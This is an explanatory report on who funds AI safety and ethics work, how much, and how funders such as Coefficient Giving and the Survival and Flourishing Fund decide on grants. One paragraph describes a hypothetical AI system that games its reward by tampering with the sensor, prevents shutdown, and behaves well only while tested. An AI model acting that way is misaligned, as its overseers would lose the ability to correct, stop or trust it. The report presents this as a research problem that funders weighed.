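# How philanthropic funders prioritise and frame AI risk, ethics and governance

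## Who pays for work on AI's risks and ethics, and how much?

A small number of philanthropic donors pay for much of the research, training and advocacy on the dangers and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) outside companies and governments. Those who concentrate on the most severe dangers gave roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, between 70 and 75 per cent of it through one organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Estimates for 2026 are more than three times as high. Older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur also fund work on AI, but are more interested in its effects on workers, citizens and the press. Since 2025, AI companies and the people they have made rich have also become a source of funding. They have pledged far more than everyone else but have so far paid out little of it.

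AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse a system or it escapes human control. AI ethics deals with fairness, rights, accountability and the distribution of power, mostly in systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants. AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and both safety and ethics donors fund it. Campos and Schiff acknowledge in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the line between safety and ethics is rough. People on both sides worry about privacy, manipulation and lost jobs, and both want independent audits. Campos and Schiff distinguish the safety side by its attention to catastrophe, including human extinction, and its leaning towards technical research.

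### Kinds of funder, and how a grant happens

A private foundation is a charity typically endowed by one family or company. It invests the endowment, and its staff give some of the money away each year. A donor adviser looks for promising projects and recommends them to rich clients, who provide the money. A pooled fund collects gifts from many donors and lets a small team decide how to spend them. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that dates from 2017, makes small grants, usually between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. A regrantor is a person who receives a budget from a donor and decides how to spend it. Manifund, an online platform that publishes all its grants, works partly through regrantors.

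Most grants begin either with a public call for applications or with a member of the funder's staff looking for work worth supporting. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. A staff member reads the plan and the budget, talks to people who know the applicants, and writes a recommendation for someone else to approve. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder then pays the grant, often in yearly instalments, and the grantee reports back. A funder can announce a sum when it opens a call, approves a grant or pays it, and these moments may be years apart, which is one reason to be wary of headline figures.

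### Three groups

The first group is close to effective altruism, a movement named by a group of Oxford academics in 2011 that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, but it is looking for other donors. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises donors but also spends some funds at its own discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

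Campos and Schiff put this group at the centre of the "AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector", their term for everyone who tries to reduce extreme risks from AI through private giving. They trace the sector to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation founded in 2000 to hasten the development of AI more capable than people at any mental task. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of such AI. A handful of private donors sustained it. The sector's early culture drew on transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future, and on an online community devoted to improving its own reasoning. Effective altruism joined these influences in the 2010s and became dominant. Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme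 the following year and quickly became the main grantmaker. Campos and Schiff put its total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, and it committed more than that in 2025 alone.

They also describe the sector as elite-led, unlike the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on and built a mass following. This description fits how the sector is funded. A movement with few members and very rich donors can grow fast, but it depends heavily on what those donors believe.

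The second group consists of foundations that were giving money away long before AI was a cause. Ford's wealth came from cars, MacArthur's from insurance and Knight's from newspapers. Omidyar Network, through which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar gives, is much younger but has similar interests. These funders mostly came to AI through their existing work on civil rights, labour, journalism and democracy, so they lean towards ethics and governance. Several also give jointly through Humanity AI (2026), which opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in September.

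The third group, which has links with both of the others, consists of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and staff. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences programme, came from Coefficient Giving. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the older foundations, has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities use AI in public services.

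### The amounts

The table covers only AI safety funding. Apart from Coefficient Giving's own figures, the amounts are third-party estimates from mid-2026, and some are little better than informed guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (own figure); about $400 million (outside count) | More than $1 billion | Own figures are commitments |
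| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million | About $350 million | First half of 2026, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | Guess at the safety share of $1 billion for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million | Its stated plans for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Its announced range for 2026 |
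| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | About $20 million | One research programme in 2025; estimate for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | About $20 million | New in 2026 |
| Manifund | About $6 million | About $6 million | Pace of the first half of 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | About $4 million | Planned growth from $400,000 |

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that works on misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of those systems. Schmidt Sciences belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Safety research is one part of its AI portfolio, most of which aims at useful applications and faster progress. Lightcone Commons is a new fund that runs quick grant rounds. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety and began making grants in 2026.

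For 2025 the column adds up to about $490 million or $540 million, depending on which figure is used for Coefficient Giving. Either sum is less than a thousandth of what Americans gave to charity that year ($617 billion). If the 2026 estimates hold, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to a little over half, because other funders are growing even faster. Those estimates are very uncertain, however. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and a single client's decision can make a donor adviser's total jump or stall.

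The table omits Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Omidyar Network because their AI grants sit inside broader programmes, and a yearly total would depend on whether one counts grants such as those to a newsroom that reports on algorithms. Any comparison of safety and ethics funding therefore sets a fairly firm safety figure against an ethics figure that depends on which grants are included.

### Why the totals disagree

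Adding up the table overstates the money, since funders give to one another. Lightcone Commons got its first funds from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, so a dollar from Tallinn could be counted under both his own fund and Lightcone. Coefficient Giving also supports BlueDot. The $50 million cities programme could likewise be counted twice if Rockefeller and the OpenAI Foundation each reported the full amount. Double counting probably has little effect on the large totals, because the funds that receive money from other funders are small.

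Secrecy works the other way. Some funders never publish certain grants, and donors who give on private advice may publish nothing at all.

Funders also categorise the same work differently. The OpenAI Foundation puts biosecurity, which includes defence against pathogens designed with the help of AI, in its "AI resilience" programme. Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately from AI, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. A biosecurity grant would therefore count towards the OpenAI Foundation's AI total but not Coefficient Giving's.

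The two figures for Coefficient Giving in 2025 measure different things. Its own figure of $351 million covers commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means paying for people, training and institutions so that a field can grow. The outside count of about $400 million is the total of 226 public grants from two of its funds. One is for "navigating transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the other is for opportunities across global catastrophic risks in general. The second fund can support work unrelated to AI, and the first can support policy work, which the organisation's own category appears to exclude. Both differences raise the outside count, while the omission of unpublished grants lowers it. The gap of about $49 million is probably the net effect, but the published figures are not detailed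 enough to break it down further.

The organisation's own annual figures are the better guide to growth because they cover the same category each year. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of these commitments cover several years. Its grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. If such grants are counted in full in the year they are approved, as the word "committed" suggests, a good part of the 2026 total will reach grantees in 2027 or later.

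### Money from the AI companies

The gap between money promised and money paid is far larger for the AI companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by that non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint its board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Olson's lower figure of about $130 billion covers only the 26 per cent stake. On paper, this holding makes the foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

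The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025, none of it for AI safety. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported in early December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

It is hard to tell how much of this will go to AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Early spending in two of these areas also counts towards an older $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, for which Taylor gives no end date. AI resilience has three initial parts, of which only the third is entirely AI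 safety work: the effect of AI on children and young people, biosecurity, and "AI model safety", which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting faults.

The OpenAI Foundation has already made large grants for purposes other than reducing AI's risks. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets that received a further $50 million. The foundation's $1 billion, let alone its $167 billion, should therefore not be counted as money for reducing AI's risks.

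Anthropic's funding comes through three channels, all in shares. The company first sold stock to the public in November 2026, at $83 a share, and the value of every pledge now changes with the share price.

The first channel is a corporate fund, a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the board may add a further 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent of a set baseline. Anthropic preferred this form to a charity because it can then switch between kinds of giving, from donations to non-profits to direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. When Anthropic announced the plan in October, it had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive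 support (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Since then the company has put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found no timetable for giving any of it away. The fund may also do less for AI safety than its link to Anthropic suggests, because Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company and its example of a use for the fund is help for workers disrupted by AI.

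Employees are the second channel. About half take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, the employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and the company's match roughly $53 billion. Most of these employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Many of the shares are held in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

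The largest single pledge, and the least firm, comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders. They say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing for the share sale. They are not legally binding, and the founders have yet to settle amounts, dates or recipients. The founders may also have to wait up to a year from the listing before they can sell most of their shares.

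Pollard also reports a widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Donors may not give all that they intend to, and the estimate covers all causes, from global health to animal welfare. But even a twentieth of it would exceed everything that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. This wealth depends on the success of the companies whose products much of the field exists to scrutinise, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

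Anthropic's existing commitments outside these channels are smaller and mostly for other purposes. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits to help those organisations use AI. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending, not charity. It has also pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter, the anti-poverty charity GLIDE and the city firefighters' toy programme.

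## How does a funder decide whether AI deserves its money?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) observed that many funders choose a cause out of personal passion and become analytical only when they choose a strategy within it. It thought the choice of cause might matter most, so it compared AI with unrelated causes such as immigration policy. At foundations whose trustees have already settled on a mission, such as democracy, labour or the arts, staff instead ask how AI affects that mission. Either way, someone must then choose among the applicants, and funders have developed quite different processes for this.

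### Comparing AI with other causes

Open Philanthropy first examined a possible cause through a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helped it decide which causes to study further. Staff asked what the problem was, what a donor could do about it and who was already working on it. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) answers these questions for AI. By then staff had been discussing the subject for several years and had published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists. They relied heavily on two scientific advisers: Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford.

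They thought machines might do most or all human mental work this century, and that people might misuse such machines or lose control of them. A donor could pay for technical research, for work in law, ethics, economics and policy, or for training. Very few people were doing any of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million a year. When the Future of Life Institute invited applications for grants from Elon Musk's $10 million, it received about 300, requesting nearly $100 million in total. An application doesn't prove that a project is worth funding, but when researchers ask for nearly ten times the money on offer, another donor can probably find something to fund.

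A year later, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016) that Open Philanthropy would bet more senior staff time on AI that year than on any other cause. Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, considered this time scarcer than money. He argued for the decision using three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how far money can help).

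On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He held that estimate with only "moderate robustness" and was confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent. But misuse or an accident could do damage on a global scale, and even after discounting for a 10 per cent chance, he thought the stakes exceeded those of anything in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy. He tentatively ranked job losses and greater inequality lower because he expected them to do less damage at worst, attract more attention from others, and develop gradually, leaving time to respond.

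AI research as a whole was well funded, so the case for neglectedness rested on work on catastrophic risks, which few organisations did. Most of these organisations had ties to effective altruism, and their staff overlapped little with mainstream machine-learning researchers, who had little professional incentive to take an interest. Musk, the one private donor on a similar scale, had turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky admitted that the gap might close by itself, since several well-funded laboratories had expressed interest in safety and could end up doing everything he had in mind.

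Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he had once believed it would differ so much from the AI of the day that early technical work would be wasted. He changed his mind because that argument was much weaker if the technology arrived within 20 years, and because researchers had shown him problems that seemed worth tackling whatever the date.

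One such problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A system confined to a video game can do this only by playing well. A far more capable system with access to the outside world might get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off. Testing might not reveal this behaviour, because it could appear only once the system had the means. Karnofsky also thought the first projects would have some value even if they produced no useful results, because they would leave more people able to work on the risks later.

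He remained lukewarm about tractability, seeing "a reasonable amount of potential", but judged that sufficient given the other two criteria. In effect he treated the three as factors to multiply, so enormous stakes and a neglected field could make up for a modest chance of progress.

Two of Karnofsky's three criteria depend on the 20-year estimate. It makes the cause urgent, and it is one of the two reasons for thinking early research useful. Someone who put the probability at 1 per cent instead of 10 would cut the expected stakes by a factor of ten and have less reason to focus on the scenario in which early research helps. Karnofsky said he had not been able to share every important input to his thinking publicly, so outsiders could not fully check the estimate.

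### Accepting that most grants may fail

Many funders would have stopped at a lukewarm verdict. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it practises what it calls hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants may fail if a few very large successes could justify the whole portfolio. Its 2016 essay on the approach compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy regarded the two as equally good because they have the same expected value, which is 500 deaths prevented when each outcome is weighted by its probability.

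Open Philanthropy leaned towards the gamble partly for historical reasons. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that helped to bring about the Green Revolution, which some credit with saving a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick financed crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success like these could make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy conceded, in a note to the essay, that there may be an unknown number of forgotten failures behind the famous successes. It also argued that donors answer to neither voters nor shareholders and should therefore take the risks that governments and companies avoid.

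The doctrine lowers the standard of proof. Strong evidence usually takes years and much money to gather, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Open Philanthropy therefore did not require strong evidence, expert consensus or a high chance of success, and it did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing.

Such reasoning could justify almost any grant. If the imagined benefit is large enough, even a tiny chance of achieving it yields a large expected value, and outsiders cannot check either number. In *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a sympathetic reader proposed a study to count how often such grants succeed. Successes would be hard to count for AI, even over a long period, because the hoped-for result is that a catastrophe does not happen.

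Coefficient Giving has since become more guarded. In *Hits-Based Giving*, its current statement of the doctrine, it suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a reason to sometimes choose a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. Staff now forecast a grant's odds of success and track the accuracy of those forecasts. They also turn down projects if they cannot tell what success would look like, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky was ready to back groups largely for their leadership and mission. Forecasts are a useful check on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a laboratory will hire the team it promised, but they help much less with a single estimate about the next 20 years.

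### When success itself might do harm

The worst outcome in the two-grant example is a wasted million, but a grant for AI policy could also do harm. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy he often could not tell whether achieving a goal, such as tighter regulation, would make a catastrophe more or less likely. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the doubt is about whether the effect is positive or negative.

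Such doubt can double the cost of each unit of expected benefit. Take a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose the chance of benefit is only 30 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the grantee reaches its goal but the goal turns out to be a mistake, causing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to (0.3 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 each.

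In a footnote, Muehlhauser himself reaches the same price differently, by keeping the 40 per cent chance of success but assuming that failures do no harm.

| Version of the $1 million grant | 100 units of benefit | Nothing | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of harm | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Harm replaces some successes | 30% | 60% | 10% | 20 units | $50,000 |
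| Harm replaces some failures (Muehlhauser) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Doubling the price takes twice as much harm in Muehlhauser's version, where harm replaces failures, as it does when harm replaces successes. Turning a failure into a harm removes 100 units of value, but turning a success into a harm removes 200, because the funder loses the benefit and also gets the damage. His version suits a worry about execution, such as a clumsy campaign that sets back its own cause. If the worry is that the goal itself may be wrong, the harm has to replace successes, and the grant loses value faster. If 20 of the 40 points of success become harm, the grant is worth nothing, whereas taking the same 20 points from the failures leaves half its value.

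Open Philanthropy approved grants only above a "bar", a minimum benefit per dollar, although Muehlhauser had not settled what the bar should be for work on the long-term future. At a bar of one unit per $40,000, the grant in the example would pass only if there were no doubt about whether it would do good or harm. Muehlhauser found that this doubt, called sign uncertainty, pushed many goals below the bar, and that it troubled him more often in AI governance than in technical research.

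These percentages are guesses. A colleague who put the chance of harm at 5 points instead of 10 would get a price of about $33,000 and approve the grant, and no available evidence could show which figure was right. The usual complaint about invented precision is therefore fair. Open Philanthropy replied in its essay that the concept helps even though a precise estimate is often impossible. In practice, its staff asked how much good a project would do if everything went right and how much damage it would do if it were misguided. Coefficient Giving still works this way, and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. Used like this, the arithmetic helps show which guess matters most (here, the one about the goal), but it is worth very little as measurement.

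### Whom the funder consults

Because the numbers come from judgement, it matters who is judging. Before the 2016 decision, Karnofsky's team approached AI researchers it did not already know well and tried particularly hard to find sceptics. By the time he wrote, it had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Most had given the risks little thought but seemed broadly supportive. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and became slightly more confident.

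Giving these conversations only slight weight is about right. The team spoke to a couple of highly sceptical researchers, but a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk, so the sample leaned towards agreement. The conversations were confidential and often short. The general goodwill of people who have not studied a question is also weak evidence about the answer.

The 2015 investigation's reasoning about expert opinion is more troubling. Many well-known researchers had signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and the attached research agenda mentioned loss of control among many other issues. Open Philanthropy's staff did not know how many signatories were really worried about it. They reasoned that if the signatories were worried, the danger should be taken more seriously, but that a lack of worry was also grounds for concern, because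 it meant the people best placed to examine the danger had signed without engaging with the question. Signing without engaging would be good evidence that experts were neglecting the issue, but it would not be evidence about how large the danger is.

Karnofsky knew he might be in what he called an "echo chamber", in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his view. His other reservations were that careless publicity might provoke premature regulation and that catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, but an echo chamber could distort his judgement of those too. His colleague Daniel Dewey had worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky saw such links as an advantage because they gave Open Philanthropy access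 to the people who had thought hardest about the subject.

His defence, in the essay on hits-based giving, was unusually frank. He shared a house with friends who had similar interests and who were among the people whose opinions he valued most. If a few outstanding grants do most of the good, he argued, a rule against taking friends' advice might exclude those grants. Staff would disclose their connections to the decision-maker, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties, but they would still sometimes support a project that appealed to their friends and to hardly anyone else.

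The argument holds if the circle has better judgement than outsiders, but people inside an echo chamber cannot easily tell whether their judgement is better. Disclosing personal relationships to colleagues helps, but it does not let the public check them. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organisations.

### Starting from a mission

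A foundation with a standing mission can decide whether to fund work on AI without estimating when transformative AI will arrive. The staff of a foundation that protects low-paid workers, for example, would first ask where AI already affects those workers, such as through software that sets shifts, screens job applicants or measures how fast people pack boxes. They would then ask which of their existing grantees, perhaps a union or a legal aid centre, are running into these problems and what those groups lack. They would compare a possible grant with other uses of the same budget, such as a minimum wage campaign, but not with malaria nets or the prevention of an AI catastrophe, and would make the grant if it did the most for low-paid workers.

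Foundations see AI differently depending on their missions. Staff at an arts foundation would probably begin with illustrators whose work has gone into training data, and staff at a democracy foundation with faked recordings of candidates. Unlike newcomers, older foundations have years of experience in their field, grantees who hear about trouble early, and some standing with the people affected.

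Coefficient Giving counters that a donation might save ten lives in one place and a thousand in another. A foundation that never looks beyond its mission will not discover that its money could do more good elsewhere. It may also overlook a danger that no foundation's mission covers, as was roughly the case with catastrophic AI risk in 2015.

But a ranking of causes also reflects a mission, though a less visible one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) notes, people disagree about what counts as a public purpose, and donors decide for themselves how much to give and to what. Karnofsky gave priority to risks that could become global catastrophes. That test puts an injustice that steadily harms a minority at a large disadvantage, however certain the harm is, so he ranked jobs and inequality below misuse and accidents. The imaginary labour foundation would rank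 them first because its mission is different, and neither funder would have miscalculated.

Critics who start from justice object more fundamentally that a sum of benefits ignores who receives them and whether anyone has been wronged. Coefficient Giving partly answers this by avoiding a single ranking. It divides its money between several "worldviews", broad ideas of what doing good consists in, and compares projects within each. This protects some causes from always losing to whichever one has the highest imaginable stakes, but it gives the people affected no part in choosing the worldviews.

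### Choosing the grants

Once AI is on the list, a funder can issue a request for proposals, a public call with a list of topics. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call ranged from proving that programs meet their specifications to regulating autonomous weapons and forecasting the labour market. An expert panel reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the grants and would have refused to take part if non-technical staff had chosen the winners. But Coefficient Giving argues that unusual ideas tend to drop out when a decision requires a compromise between many views, which is a serious weakness of expert panels for a hits-based funder. It usually defers to the staff member who knows the subject best, and it once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days.

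Some donors delegate the decision to regrantors. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each on average. A project needs the approval of only one regrantor, so the donor's main safeguard is the choice of regrantor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process (the *S* stands for simulation), which is meant to keep the enthusiasm of individuals while making several of them compete. According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, and keep the final say themselves. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with an ordinary foundation, where the donor sets a broad direction and defers on the details. In an S-process, the evaluators describe what they would do with every possible budget, and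 the donor gives the most money to those who make the best case.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve slopes downwards because an applicant spends its first money on its best ideas. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much good he expects from letting each of them direct another dollar. Software then combines the curves into one list of grants.

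In a simplified, invented case, a donor gives two evaluators, Ana and Ben, $100,000 each. A laboratory, a training course and a law clinic have applied for funding. Ana rates the first dollar to the laboratory at 10 points and the first dollar to the course at 6, and sees no value in the clinic. Ben rates the clinic at 8 and the course at 6, and sees no value in the laboratory. Each rating falls by one point for every $20,000 the applicant receives, whoever gives it. The software spends both budgets at the same time, in small amounts, always on the applicant that each evaluator rates highest at that moment.

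Ben spends $40,000 on the clinic, which brings its rating down to 6, level with the course. He then divides his remaining $60,000 equally between the two. Ana spends everything on the laboratory. Its rating ends at 5, but Ben's money has brought the course down to 4.5.

| Applicant | Ana's first rating | Ben's first rating | From Ana | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
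| Law clinic | 0 | 8 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Training course | 6 | 6 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

On her own, Ana would have given the course $10,000, but here she gives it nothing because Ben has already paid for the part she valued most. The course receives the least money, although both evaluators like it. The clinic gets $70,000 even though one of the two evaluators considers it worthless, so one convinced evaluator is enough to get a project funded.

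The fund partly corrects for this with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. If it averaged Ana's and Ben's curves and had $100,000 to spend alone, it would give $48,000 to the laboratory, $44,000 to the course and only $8,000 to the clinic.

Both patterns occur in real rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommendations from twelve evaluators, with Tallinn as the donor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, all but $46,000 of it through three evaluators concerned with freedom. FAR AI, a research group, received $919,000, of which $676,000 came through the imaginary average.

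The same round shows how far this process can answer the complaint about justice. Besides six general evaluators, the Survival and Flourishing Fund appointed three to a Freedom Track, on AI and concentrated authority, and three to a Fairness Track, on who gains and who loses from AI. It expected each track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the freedom evaluators directed $14 million and the fairness evaluators $1.8 million. The published figures do not show whether Tallinn trusted the fairness evaluators less or whether they saw fewer good uses for the money. Evaluators could choose any application, though, and projects flagged for fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million. For 2026 the fund kept both tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach work that earlier rounds had passed over.

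The curves are useful partly because they continue past the point where the budget runs out. The fund reran the 2025 calculation with an extra $5 million and published the result for other donors to use in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*.

The method asks a lot of its evaluators. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by an evaluator from the 2026 round, argues that some evaluators drew curves that did not match their opinions. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after the critic objected. Evaluators had to skim about 200 applications, and the critic probably read none in full. Decisions came five months after the deadline. Even so, the critic guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same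 budget.

The organisers replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide the work among themselves. The fund also makes advance payments, called speculation grants, for urgent cases, and had approved more than $8 million of these in April and May. This answers the complaint about speed fairly well, but it does not deal with the mismatched curves. The software turns even a careless curve into an exact sum of money, which is the S-process's own form of invented precision.

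Oliver Habryka, one of the designers of the S-process, opened a rival version to other donors in 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes funding rounds every three months, in which donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one donor wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Donors can read the evaluators' arguments and watch their debates, which should make weak reasoning easier to spot. They can also bring in their own evaluators, including people Tallinn would not have chosen. But evaluators normally earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to recommend projects that donors already favour.

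## Why do funders worry about misuse and the pace of progress?

Coefficient Giving has worried about misuse, the speed of progress and AI systems escaping human control since it first looked into AI in 2015. Misuse is easy to picture because it takes only a powerful tool and someone who wants to do harm with it. Fast progress matters mainly because it leaves less time to deal with every other danger. How much the speed of progress should worry a donor depends on forecasts that have changed a lot since 2016.

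### The argument about misuse

Karnofsky set out the argument for Open Philanthropy in 2016:

1. Advanced AI could greatly speed up the development of other technologies, some of them enormously powerful.
2. Authoritarian rulers, terrorists or others in search of power might get hold of those technologies.
3. They could then do almost unlimited damage, some of it permanent and worldwide.
4. People may be able to do something now that makes this less likely.

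He hedged the last two steps. The damage would be nearly limitless only if AI advanced a dangerous enough technology far enough, and he claimed only that it was worth asking whether early preparation could help. He did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

The argument also depends on attackers getting well ahead of defenders at least once, a premise Karnofsky did not spell out. AI that helps one person design a pathogen can help another design a vaccine. Attackers could plausibly get that far ahead in biology, where a virus can spread around the world in weeks while a vaccine takes months to make. This is less obvious in computing, where a software company can send out a fix overnight.

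Open Philanthropy's early examples of misuse mostly involved governments. In its 2015 investigation, it suggested that states could use machine learning to sift the vast amounts of surveillance data they collect, and that cyberattacks would become more dangerous as everyday devices went online. Its most ambitious example was a system that managed, or even automated, a country's military strategy. Even the expectation that a rival would build such a system could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to do anything about. The small institutes that then made up the field had concentrated on loss of control instead.

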